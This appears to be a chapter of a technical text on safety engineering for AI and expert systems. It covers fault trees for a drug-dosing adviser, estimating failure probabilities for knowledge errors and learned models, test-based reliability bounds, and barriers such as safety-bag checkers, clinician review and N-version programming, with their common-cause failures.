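- A patient receives a toxic dose (AND)
  - The adviser recommends a toxic dose (OR)
    - A false input makes the dose too high (I)
    - The wrong threshold makes the dose too high (AND)
      - Rule 1 has a threshold of 30 instead of 50 (D1)
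      - The patient's clearance is at least 30 but below 50, and nothing else lowers the dose (K1)
    - The missing rule makes the dose too high (AND)
      - No rule lowers the dose for patients on amiodarone (D2)
      - The patient takes amiodarone, and nothing else lowers the dose (K2)
    - The code or hardware fails in a way that makes the dose too high (F)
  - The pharmacist does not notice (P)

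The tree has no branch for the engine choosing the wrong rule, because the developers gave rule 2 the lowest priority, so it always fires last. If they had not specified the order, the tree would need another defect and another triggering case. If the engine ignored the priorities, that would be a code failure and would belong under F.

For any one recommendation, the probabilities are:

- False input (I): 0.002
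- A case that triggers the wrong threshold (K1): 0.001
- A case that triggers the missing rule (K2): 0.004
- Code or hardware failure (F): 0.00001
- The pharmacist misses a toxic dose (P): 0.1

D1 and D2 each have a probability of 1, since both errors are known to be in the program. False inputs count here only if they lead to a toxic dose, so a misspelt surname, for example, would not count.

As an equation, the tree is:

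T = (I + D1·K1 + D2·K2 + F) · P

Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal cut sets. Assume for now that the pharmacist is equally likely to miss a toxic dose whatever its cause:

| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| {I, P} | 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| {D1, K1, P} | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| {D2, K2, P} | 1 × 0.004 × 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| {F, P} | 0.00001 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |
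| Total | | 0.000701 |

The total is about 0.0007, or seven toxic doses in 10,000 recommendations. The two knowledge errors account for about 70% of it. Perfect code and hardware would make almost no difference, while adding the amiodarone rule would reduce the total to about 0.0003.

Adding the cut sets counts some patients twice, such as those who take amiodarone and have a clearance of 40, but here the effect is small. It can be larger when a tree includes conditions that are nearly always true. In the boiler study, three cut sets contain the same pressure-sensor fault, each with a different pair of working level sensors. Each cut set has a probability of about 0.00044, and Jahanian and colleagues add them to get 0.0013. But they assume that each level sensor works 99.9% of the time, so the three cut sets almost always occur together. On their figures, the combined probability should be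 about 0.00044, a third of the published total. Standing defects are always present, so analysts who include them should check for this overlap.

### When the pharmacist uses the same guideline

The figure of 0.0007 depends on the assumption that the pharmacist is equally likely to miss every kind of toxic dose. Suppose instead that the engineers wrote the rules from the hospital's dosing guideline, which omits the interaction with amiodarone, and that the pharmacist checks doses against the same guideline. The pharmacist still catches 90% of the other toxic doses, but misses 80% of the interaction cases because the standard dose agrees with the guideline. In the remaining 20%, the pharmacist happens to remember the interaction and catches the error.

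The incomplete guideline is now a common cause. It explains why the program has no amiodarone rule and why the check usually fails when that rule is needed. In the tree, the analyst replaces D2 with "the guideline omits amiodarone" and gives the pharmacist's failure in these cases its own event, with a probability of 0.8:

| Cause of the toxic dose | Same miss rate for all causes | Shared guideline |
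|---|---|---|
| False input | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Wrong threshold | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Missing interaction rule | 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.0004 | 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.0032 |
| Code or hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.000701 | 0.003501 |

The total rises fivefold, to about 0.0035, although the program makes the same recommendations as before. The missing rule now accounts for more than 90% of the risk.

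The pharmacist now misses about half of all toxic doses, because the interaction cases are the most common kind. A hospital could easily overlook this if it measured the pharmacist's miss rate by planting typing errors in test prescriptions. It would find a rate of 10% and might use that figure for the whole tree.

The tree also helps the hospital compare remedies:

| Change | Probability of a toxic dose |
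|---|---|
| None | 0.0035 |
| The pharmacist misses half as many of the other toxic doses | 0.0034 |
| The pharmacist uses a reference that includes amiodarone, and misses 10% of the interaction cases | 0.0007 |
| The developers add the amiodarone rule to the program | 0.0003 |

Asking the pharmacist to check more carefully against the same guideline achieves almost nothing. Giving the pharmacist a better reference helps a good deal and could also reveal other interactions that the guideline omits. Adding the rule helps most with this error but would leave the pharmacist as dependent on the guideline as before.

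All these comparisons depend on someone having thought of amiodarone. If nobody on the team knew about the interaction, the tree would have no branch for it. The calculated total would be about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the real risk, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the missing branch.

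## Whether knowledge errors can be given probabilities

The dose adviser's fault tree used invented probabilities, but a hospital that relied on such a tree would need real ones. It could get some from its records, for example by counting how many of its digoxin patients also take amiodarone. It is much less clear where to get a probability for an error nobody has found yet, and some safety engineers think it is a mistake to look for one.

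### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf considers fault trees and FMEA unsuitable for AI systems because engineers developed both for hardware, whose random failures have measurable rates, while software failures are systematic. Khlaaf's example of a systematic failure is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time.

Khlaaf concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and adds that it would not help engineers find the design flaws behind the failures. Khlaaf is right that probabilities would not identify the flaws, since a hospital that knew its adviser gave a toxic dose in 0.5% of cases would still not know which rule to repair. But analysts also use fault trees to trace causes, which requires no probabilities. For example, Leveson and Harvey found the dangerous sequence in the FIREWHEEL spacecraft's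 program by working backwards through the code.

If nobody can estimate how often a knowledge error causes harm, that is a problem for preliminary hazard analysis as well as for fault trees. Khlaaf's own method grades each hazard by its severity and likelihood, and Khlaaf acknowledges that determining the probability of failure for an AI system is an open problem.

### Fixed errors and random cases

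The usual reply is that an error can be constant while the cases that trigger it arrive at random. The adviser's wrong kidney threshold is the same every day, but nobody knows whether the next patient will have a clearance of 40. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) accepts that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that in this sense software reliability is meaningless. But the program receives a random sequence of inputs from its surroundings, so its failures are random too.

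The probability of failure on the next case is a sum over all possible inputs:

p = Σ Pr(x) · F(x)

Here, Pr(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. Engineers call the full set of values Pr(x) the operational profile. Only the input is random, because F(x) is fixed once the developers finish the program.

Suppose the wrong threshold is the adviser's only error, so that it gives a toxic dose to every patient with a clearance from 30 to 49 and to nobody else. With invented figures for two wards, the sum is:

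| Kidney clearance | Does the adviser fail? | Ward for young adults | Ward for elderly patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | No (0) | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 30 to 49 | Yes (1) | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 50 or above | No (0) | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| Probability of failure (p) | | 0.004 | 0.25 |

The same program is more than 60 times as likely to fail on the second ward, so a failure probability always applies to a program in a particular place of use.

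If the cases are independent, the probability of at least one failure in n cases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. On the young adults' ward, the chance of at least one toxic recommendation in 100 cases is therefore about one in three.

The formula counts failures whatever their cause, so it covers knowledge errors as well as bugs. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) uses a similar measure for programs that plan responses to events. It defines reliability as the probability that the system successfully plans and carries out a response to a request before the deadline. The measure includes failures that come from the nature of AI planning and would remain even if programmers removed every bug.

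### When the operating conditions change

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject this reply for most software. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but not that the probability of success is the same every time. One of their examples is a program that counts its runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. Another program mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020.

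A million copies of a system running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, although a statistician might treat them alike. A problem that takes more than an hour to develop could appear in the long run but not in any of the short ones.

These examples show that a long run without failures can be misleading, but they don't show that the formula is wrong. A test that never includes 29 February is a poor sample of the days on which people will use the program. Some knowledge-based systems also fit the assumption better than this software does. An adviser that starts each consultation afresh has no counter to overflow, and the order in which patients arrive doesn't affect its advice.

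The program's surroundings still change, however. If cardiologists begin to prescribe amiodarone more often, the missing interaction rule will harm more patients. If a bacterium becomes resistant to penicillin, F(x) itself changes, because advice that used to be right is now wrong. A hospital would need to keep checking both the profile and the medical facts for as long as it used the estimate.

The cases also have to be independent. A patient who stays for ten days may generate ten nearly identical recommendations, so 3,000 recommendations for 300 patients are much weaker evidence than one recommendation for each of 3,000 patients.

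### Who decides that an answer is wrong

To find F(x), someone has to judge whether the advice was right. This can be difficult, as the evaluation of MYCIN that Rushby recounts shows. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, asked eight specialists in meningitis to compare MYCIN's choice of drugs with the choices of nine people in ten test cases. The program scored 65% and the best human prescriber 62.5%.

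The specialists judged the advice without knowing which came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that an earlier study, on blood infections, had been hard to interpret because it was not blinded and its specialists disagreed about the best treatment.

Blinding removed one source of bias, but the specialists could still disagree. If all eight judged all ten cases, each prescriber received 80 judgements, and MYCIN got 52 approvals to the best human's 50, a difference far too small to show that the program was better. Using 0.35 as MYCIN's probability of failure in a fault tree would also be odd, because by the same standard every human prescriber failed at least 37.5% of the time. Much of these failure rates may reflect disagreement among the specialists.

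For a fault tree, the analyst needs a narrower definition of failure that experts agree on, such as a dose above the stated maximum or tetracycline for a child under 8. Such a definition is close to Rushby's minimum competency and makes failures easier to count. It also gives a much lower and more useful number, because harmless second-best choices no longer count as failures.

Judges who all share the program's error will agree with one another and miss it. In the dose adviser's tree, the missing amiodarone rule affected 0.4% of recommendations, so a test of 3,000 random cases would include about 12 affected ones. Judges who checked the doses against the guideline that omits the interaction would mark all 12 as correct, and the hospital would conclude that the adviser had a perfect record.

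### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the adviser gets through n test cases without a failure, the cases are a random sample of those it will meet in use, and the standard of correctness is sound. This does not mean that p is zero, because a program with a small p can easily pass a short test. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p at 95% confidence, the analyst looks for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

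(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

The confidence level applies to the test rather than to the program. If the program's failure probability p were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of tests of n trials would finish without a failure.

The table shows the bound applied to three tests. The last column is based on the assumption that a pharmacist needs five minutes to establish the right answer to each case.

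| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on p | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 250 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | about 83,000 hours |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for such a small test. Even if the specialists had approved all of MYCIN's recommendations in the ten cases, the program could still have been failing a quarter of the time.

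A hospital could feasibly test 3,000 cases and get a useful figure. But the limit from that test would still allow up to 100 toxic recommendations a year at a hospital that makes 100,000. A million clean cases would lower the limit to 0.3 a year, or about one toxic recommendation every three years. The program could produce a million answers in an afternoon, but checking them would take one pharmacist more than 40 years of full-time work.

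The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from one of its annexes, on reusing existing software. For SIL 2, which requires a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 100, the table calls for 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence or 4,600 at 99%. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 demands support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the strict end of the SIL 2 range.

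Daniels and Tudor warn that the result applies only to the version tested. If the program fails and a developer repairs it, the count goes back to zero, because the repaired program is a different one. The same applies to any other change, unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier results. This is a serious limitation for a rule base. A hospital that adds rules every month may never complete 3,000 cases on one version, although it might reasonably keep the results for patients whom the new rules cannot affect.

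### Extremely low failure rates

Some systems need far lower probabilities than any of these. Designers of critical aircraft systems have worked to a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system exactly met this target, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a good estimate would need more than one failure.

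Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could establish a program's reliability faster by finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug is harder to find than the last, and they estimated that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

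Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives few inputs, testers can run many years' worth of them quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, they could reach the aircraft target in about 16 months. A medical adviser seems to be this kind of system, since it might see only a few dozen patients a day. But Butler and Finelli note that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. For the adviser, the pharmacist would need five minutes to check each answer.

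Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisit an argument they published in 1993. They had examined several kinds of evidence, including tests, the record of past repairs, the use of redundant parts and good engineering practice. Each could support moderate claims, but not claims of very low failure rates. Combining them helped, but the failure rate they could support was often still several orders of magnitude higher than the one required.

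Past success supports only modest claims about the future. Suppose an assessor initially treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n cases without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that the next n cases will also be free of failures. This is about one half for large n, so after a thousand successful cases, the assessor should give the next thousand only about a 50% chance of all succeeding, unless the assessor has other evidence. To be nearly sure of a billion successful cases, the assessor would need to have seen many billions already.

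Twenty years after their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini thought its message still held. Faster computers allowed much more simulated testing, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the testers' standard of correctness could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant, Sizewell B.

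Other writers have often credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, below which no claimed failure probability for software is credible. They deny having set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. A protection system with a few lines of code is easier to assess than a national air traffic control network. Strigini has remained sceptical of very low figures. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), he observes that expensive analyses of an accident's improbability often turn out to be wrong.

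### Doubt about whether an error exists

The probability that a program has an undiscovered defect expresses a reviewer's doubt, whereas the share of patients who trigger the defect is a frequency. For example, a rule about amiodarone is either in the program or missing from it, so a 10% probability that such a rule is missing describes only how unsure the reviewer is.

Littlewood and Strigini think that engineers should express this doubt as a probability too, but keep it separate from the failure rate. They point out that good practice mostly aims to avoid, remove or rule out errors, so it is evidence that a program may have no errors, but little evidence of how often a flawed program would fail. In their view, translating good practice directly into a failure rate, as some standards do, confuses the two.

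An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the reviewer is right to give a 10% probability that a rule is missing, and that its absence would make 1 recommendation in 1,000 toxic. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 0.0001 that the next recommendation will be toxic from this cause, or an average of 10 toxic recommendations in 100,000. But the hospital will almost certainly not see 10, because there is a 90% chance that it will see none from this cause and a 10% chance that it will see about 100.

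An analyst who enters only 0.0001 in the fault tree hides this from the hospital. The hospital learns more if the analyst calculates the tree twice, once with the error and once without, and states how likely each version is.

### A fault tree for an underwater vehicle

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to estimate a learned model's error rate for use in a fault tree. Its main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The vehicle uses a neural network, trained on images, to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage.

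They began with a HAZOP of the data that passes between the vehicle's programs. They identified misclassification as a possible cause of a wrong value from the recognition program, which could bring the vehicle too close to a pipe or make it collide with one. They then wrote out the events between the cause and the consequence as a chain, which became one path in a fault tree. The top event was the loss of a safe distance to the equipment, and misclassification was a basic event.

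Analysts can enter the misclassification rate into such a tree and calculate the probability of the top event, or start from a tolerable probability for the top event and calculate how reliable the network has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle comes too close only if the network misclassifies a pipe and a separate sonar check also fails, and that the sonar check fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent and the operator can tolerate a 0.00001 probability of coming too close, the network may misclassify at most 1 pipe in 1,000.

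To estimate the rate, Dong and colleagues simplified the operational-profile formula by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimated how often an input would fall in it and what share of it the network would misclassify, then multiplied the two and added up the results. They first tried this on artificial data, where the inputs were points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated misclassification rate was about 0.0049. It would have been 0.0030 if every cell had been equally likely, and was higher because the network made most of its mistakes where inputs were common.

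The network's error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, nearly four times the estimate. The researchers attribute the low rate across the cells to the network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely changed its answer. The rate may also be low because many cells contained no data, and for these the researchers took the majority vote of the network's own answers as correct. If the network gave the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, that answer would be counted as correct. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

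The method depends on several other assumptions:

- The data represent the conditions of use. Developers often collect equal numbers of each object for training, although some objects are much more common than others in practice.
- All the inputs in a small cell have the same correct answer.
- Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent, which the researchers say is hard to justify in practice.

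Images have far too many possible cells to examine. The researchers therefore compressed the nearly 200,000 values in each image from the vehicle's camera to eight numbers, and used these to estimate how common the image was. They then tested the network on small variations of a random sample of the images. Each image already has a label, so this method needs no majority vote, but its estimate leaves out anything that does not resemble an image in the collection, such as an unfamiliar object on the seabed.

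The estimates stabilised as the sample grew. They fell when the researchers trained the network on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. In a second study, with a real ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs, the same training reduced the network's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warned that such training could make the vehicle less reliable.

Dong and colleagues did not calculate a probability for the top event in the underwater case study. They suggested setting a target by comparing the vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but noted a lack of data on how well people do the job. Their work demonstrates well how to connect a learned model to a fault tree, but it does not establish whether the vehicle is safe enough. They also pointed out that only some misclassifications are dangerous. Mistaking a red traffic light for green may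 cause a crash, while mistaking green for red only causes a delay, so an analyst should enter only the dangerous kind in the tree.

### Fault trees without numbers

Analysts can also stop once they have the minimal cut sets, without assigning probabilities. In the dose adviser's tree, each cut set pairs one way for the program to recommend a toxic dose with the pharmacist's failure to notice. The hospital can therefore conclude that the pharmacist is its only protection against a wrong rule.

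Comparing cut sets by size can mislead analysts about how well a system is protected. The cut set for the wrong threshold has three events: the defect, the triggering case and the pharmacist's failure. The defect is already in the program, and a patient with a clearance of 40 will arrive sooner or later, so the system has one layer of protection, the pharmacist, rather than three.

Once the hospital knows which errors matter most, it can require more careful work on them instead of requiring a failure rate for them. IEC 61508 takes this approach to systematic faults. As Khlaaf describes it, engineers analyse the hazards and give each protective function a target safety integrity level (SIL). They can use measured failure rates to show that hardware meets the target, but for software they use increasingly rigorous development techniques as the SIL rises. The standard also recommends statistical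 testing, most strongly at SIL 4. The aviation standard DO-178C separates development rigour from failure rates more strictly. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

For a rule base, rigour could mean that every dosing rule cites its medical source, that a second expert compares it with an independent drug reference, and that testers try values on both sides of each threshold. Daniels and Tudor note that software errors are more likely at such boundaries. A tester who knew from a drug reference that the threshold should be 50 could enter a clearance of 49 and find the error immediately. A tester using random cases from the young adults' ward would need 250 on average to find it.

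The main weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how much it improves safety. Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system. There was little hard evidence that the practices worked, and hardly anyone was collecting any. Some engineers they respect want better practices and no probabilities, because they think the numbers encourage self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers choosing between two sets of practices have to ask which leads to fewer accidents, which is a question about frequency.

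Khlaaf adds that rigour of development is harder to apply to machine learning. Engineers normally gain confidence in software through techniques such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, but many of these do not carry over to learned models. A model's design sets how it learns without determining what it will learn.

A hospital with a rule-based adviser can combine the two approaches. It can count triggering cases in its records, give known defects a probability of 1 and require rigorous review of the rules that matter most. For undiscovered errors, it can enter the upper limit from testing, which is 0.001 after 3,000 test cases without an error. A pharmacist who misses 10% of toxic doses would reduce that limit to 0.0001, provided the pharmacist does not share the program's error. When the developers change the rules, the hospital has to repeat the tests or explain why the old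 results still apply.

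## Barriers against knowledge errors

A barrier is a human or automatic check that must also fail before an error causes harm. One example is the pharmacist who reviews the digoxin adviser's recommendations. In a fault tree, a barrier's failure is another input to the AND gate above the error, so the barrier's value depends on how often it fails when the error is present. Two barriers that each miss 1 in 10 errors will together miss 1 in 100 if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if they always miss the same errors.

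A barrier can also cause harm. If a check wrongly blocks an antibiotic, a patient with meningitis may go untreated, so analysts should include the wrongful block as a possible cause in the fault tree for untreated meningitis.

### A separate checker with its own rules

Railway engineers were among the first to use an expert system as a barrier. An interlocking is the equipment that prevents signallers from setting up routes on which trains could collide. ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking that ITT-Austria (later Alcatel Austria) began to develop in 1985, has two channels. One works out how to set the points and signals for a route. The other, known as the safety bag, has rules about what would be dangerous. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, describe a prototype of this checker with about 100 to 200 safety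 rules. In outline, the channels work together as follows:

1. A signaller requests a route, and the first channel works out the commands for the points and signals.
2. The safety bag receives these commands before they take effect, together with the state of the track.
3. It tests each command against its rules. One rule might forbid a green signal while another train is on the route, and another might forbid moving the points under a train.
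4. If both channels agree, the command goes to the equipment. Otherwise it goes no further, and the signal stays red.

The safety bag doesn't have to choose routes, so its rules can be simpler than the first channel's. Kantz and Koza (1995) report in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* that the first installation went into service in 1989 and that about 15 were running by 1995. ELEKTRA uses triplicated hardware to survive physical faults and different designs for its two channels to protect against design faults. Years of service at these installations show that the arrangement is practical, but not how many dangerous commands the safety bag has stopped.

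Stopping the trains is usually a safe response to a disagreement, but an aircraft has to keep flying. In *Tolerance of Design Faults*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues describe the flight controls of the Airbus A320, in which each computer runs two differently designed programs that check each other. If their results differ, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. The pilots also have a limited manual backup.

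In a hospital, as in an aircraft, simply stopping may not be safe. A safety bag for the antibiotic adviser could reject tetracycline for the six-year-old with meningitis, but withholding all advice might leave the infection untreated. The safety bag would have to request the next drug on the program's list, carbenicillin, or refer the case to a specialist.

The two programs in an A320 computer also receive the same inputs, and designing them differently does not help them detect a false input. If a nurse typed 16 instead of 6 for the child's age, the adviser and a checker that read the same record would both accept tetracycline. To catch the error, the checker would need another source for the age, such as the date of birth in the hospital's admission records.

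Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend separate checkers, which they call guards, for systems that contain learned models. They think engineers cannot currently understand these models well enough to rule out faults, and should therefore trust simpler components that they can verify. But a guard in a self-driving car must locate other vehicles, and may need a learned model to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest protecting such a guard with further guards that are simpler or built differently, the last of which is conventional software.

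### Safety reasoning inside the system

Fox and Das wanted AI systems to reason about danger while making a decision, rather than leave that to a final checker. Fox's project on Rigorously Engineered Decisions (RED) had aimed at a general design for autonomous agents that people could trust to make decisions and carry out plans at least as competently as a human. Fox and Das's book *Safe and Sound* introduces PROforma, which Fox describes as a logic-based language for specifying agents.

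A decision in PROforma consists of several candidate actions and the arguments for and against each. Applied to the digoxin adviser, the approach might work like this:

1. **General safety rules.** While choosing a dose, the program applies general rules like those in OaSiS, which add arguments against some of the candidates.
2. **Hazard detection during operation.** After treatment starts, the program checks for signs of danger, such as a high level of digoxin in the patient's blood. If it finds one, dealing with that hazard becomes a new goal.
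3. **Choice of a safer action.** The program compares possible responses, such as withholding the next dose, halving it or calling a physician, and selects the one with the best arguments behind it.

The second step could detect the effect of the missing amiodarone rule even if nobody had thought of amiodarone, because the program needs only a rule that a high digoxin level is dangerous, whatever the cause. However, this step would detect the problem only after the patient had taken at least one toxic dose, and only if someone tested the patient's blood in time.

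Fox and Thomson recommend similar "guardian" functions, which flag unusual events and intervene when a decision appears inappropriate or when nobody has acted on a hazard. But safety rules inside a program depend on the same stored facts and inference engine as the decisions they check, so one missing fact can cause both to fail. An analyst should therefore assume that failures of the rules and the decisions are more dependent than they would be with a separate checker like the safety bag.

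Few suppliers adopted active safety management of this kind. In a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Fox said he had been naive to expect AI developers to accept a duty of care, as drug companies do. Commercial suppliers concentrated on getting and keeping customers. Proving that a product is safe is expensive and may reveal that it is less effective than its supplier claims. Fox also found developers overconfident that the worst case would not happen, or that someone else would be responsible if it did. He thought most researchers considered safety irrelevant to their work or a matter for science fiction. He concluded that AI would probably need regulation like the pharmaceutical industry's.

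This is one researcher's explanation of why suppliers did not take up his own methods. Cost and weak evidence may also have mattered. Fox and Thomson acknowledged that rigorous software engineering requires scarce skills and can reduce the commercial incentive to build clinical products. The early work on OaSiS also had no trial results to show suppliers that the extra expense would prevent harm.

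### How well clinicians catch wrong advice

Many hospitals rely on a clinician to catch a program's mistakes. To put this barrier in a fault tree, an analyst needs to know how often clinicians err after seeing wrong advice, which can be much more often than they err without it.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results.

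The program's first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Few hospitals would knowingly use a program that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures don't transfer directly to practice. But they show that an analyst who used the radiologists' ordinary error rate of about 20% could greatly overestimate how well radiologists protect against the program's errors.

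More recent studies tested possible remedies, including letting the program abstain when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment on treating acute respiratory failure, in which 125 clinicians received AI advice on every case and 134 used a version that abstained on some. Without AI advice, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced their accuracy, and abstention restored it only to 55%, although the margins of error were wide. Clinicians were also more likely to leave patients without treatment they needed when the program abstained. A hospital that uses a program that abstains should therefore tell clinicians that an abstention does not mean the patient is well.

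Another possible remedy is to show the evidence for the advice, though this can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy on clinical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice only 64.6% of the time. That rate was 35% when the advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it didn't. Citations also made physicians more willing to accept correct advice, so removing them would lose that benefit.

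Explanations have similar limits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. If the hospital's guideline omits amiodarone, the dose adviser's citation of it could make matters worse by giving the pharmacist a reason to accept the toxic dose.

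Clinicians can also miss a model's error without being influenced by the model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120. The pathologist's unassisted diagnosis was also wrong in 81 of those 93 readings and right in the other 12.

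The model improved overall accuracy and rarely misled the pathologists, but they were a weak barrier against its errors. They failed to catch 78% of them, probably because the cases that were difficult for the model were also difficult for people. Training pathologists to be more sceptical of AI might have prevented some of the 12 errors, but probably would not have helped with the other 81.

### Programs that fail on the same cases

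Software engineers had already found this pattern in programs written by different people. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption.

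Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already undergone several million tests.

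Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on some tests, as many as eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, the chance of even one such test in the million would have been less than one in a billion. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, a conclusion that Ganssle quotes on his blog.

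Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains that programs can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

Pr(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

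The first term is how often the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs will fail together more often than this, even if the programmers never communicate.

The same formula applies to a program and its human reviewer if they find the same cases difficult. Suppose 1% of patients have a drug interaction that half of all developers and half of all pharmacists forget, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The probability that both the program and the pharmacist miss the interaction is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025. This is a hundred times higher than the 0.000025 we would get by multiplying their average error rates, which are each 0.005.

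Critics questioned whether students' programs were realistic, and Knight and Leveson later published a reply accusing some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. Bishop adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with OR, so an error in one condition affects the result only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs in every program, so different mistakes show up together.

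Separate programs can still help. Powell and colleagues cite a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's results that found a substantial improvement over a single program. In a NASA experiment that Bishop describes, groups of three programs failed on average a quarter as often as a single program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modeling software design diversity* that the method clearly improves reliability, but that engineers disagree about how much and find it hard to measure the dependence between programs in any particular system.

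### Shared experts, guidelines and training data

Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected their specification before the students received it, but other teams have had less reliable ones. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor shutdown programs in which the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, and two of the faults each occurred in two programs.

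A hospital's dosing guideline has the same role for a rule base as a specification has for a program. If two teams build advisers from a guideline that omits amiodarone, both advisers will probably omit it, even if the teams work independently. A shared expert creates the same problem. If the cardiologist who supplied the rules also writes the checker's safety rules or decides which test answers are correct, the cardiologist's mistaken beliefs can pass through every stage.

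Learned models can share errors through their training data. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. But versions from one model all depend on what that model learned. Two models from different companies may also have learned the same outdated dose from the same textbooks and websites.

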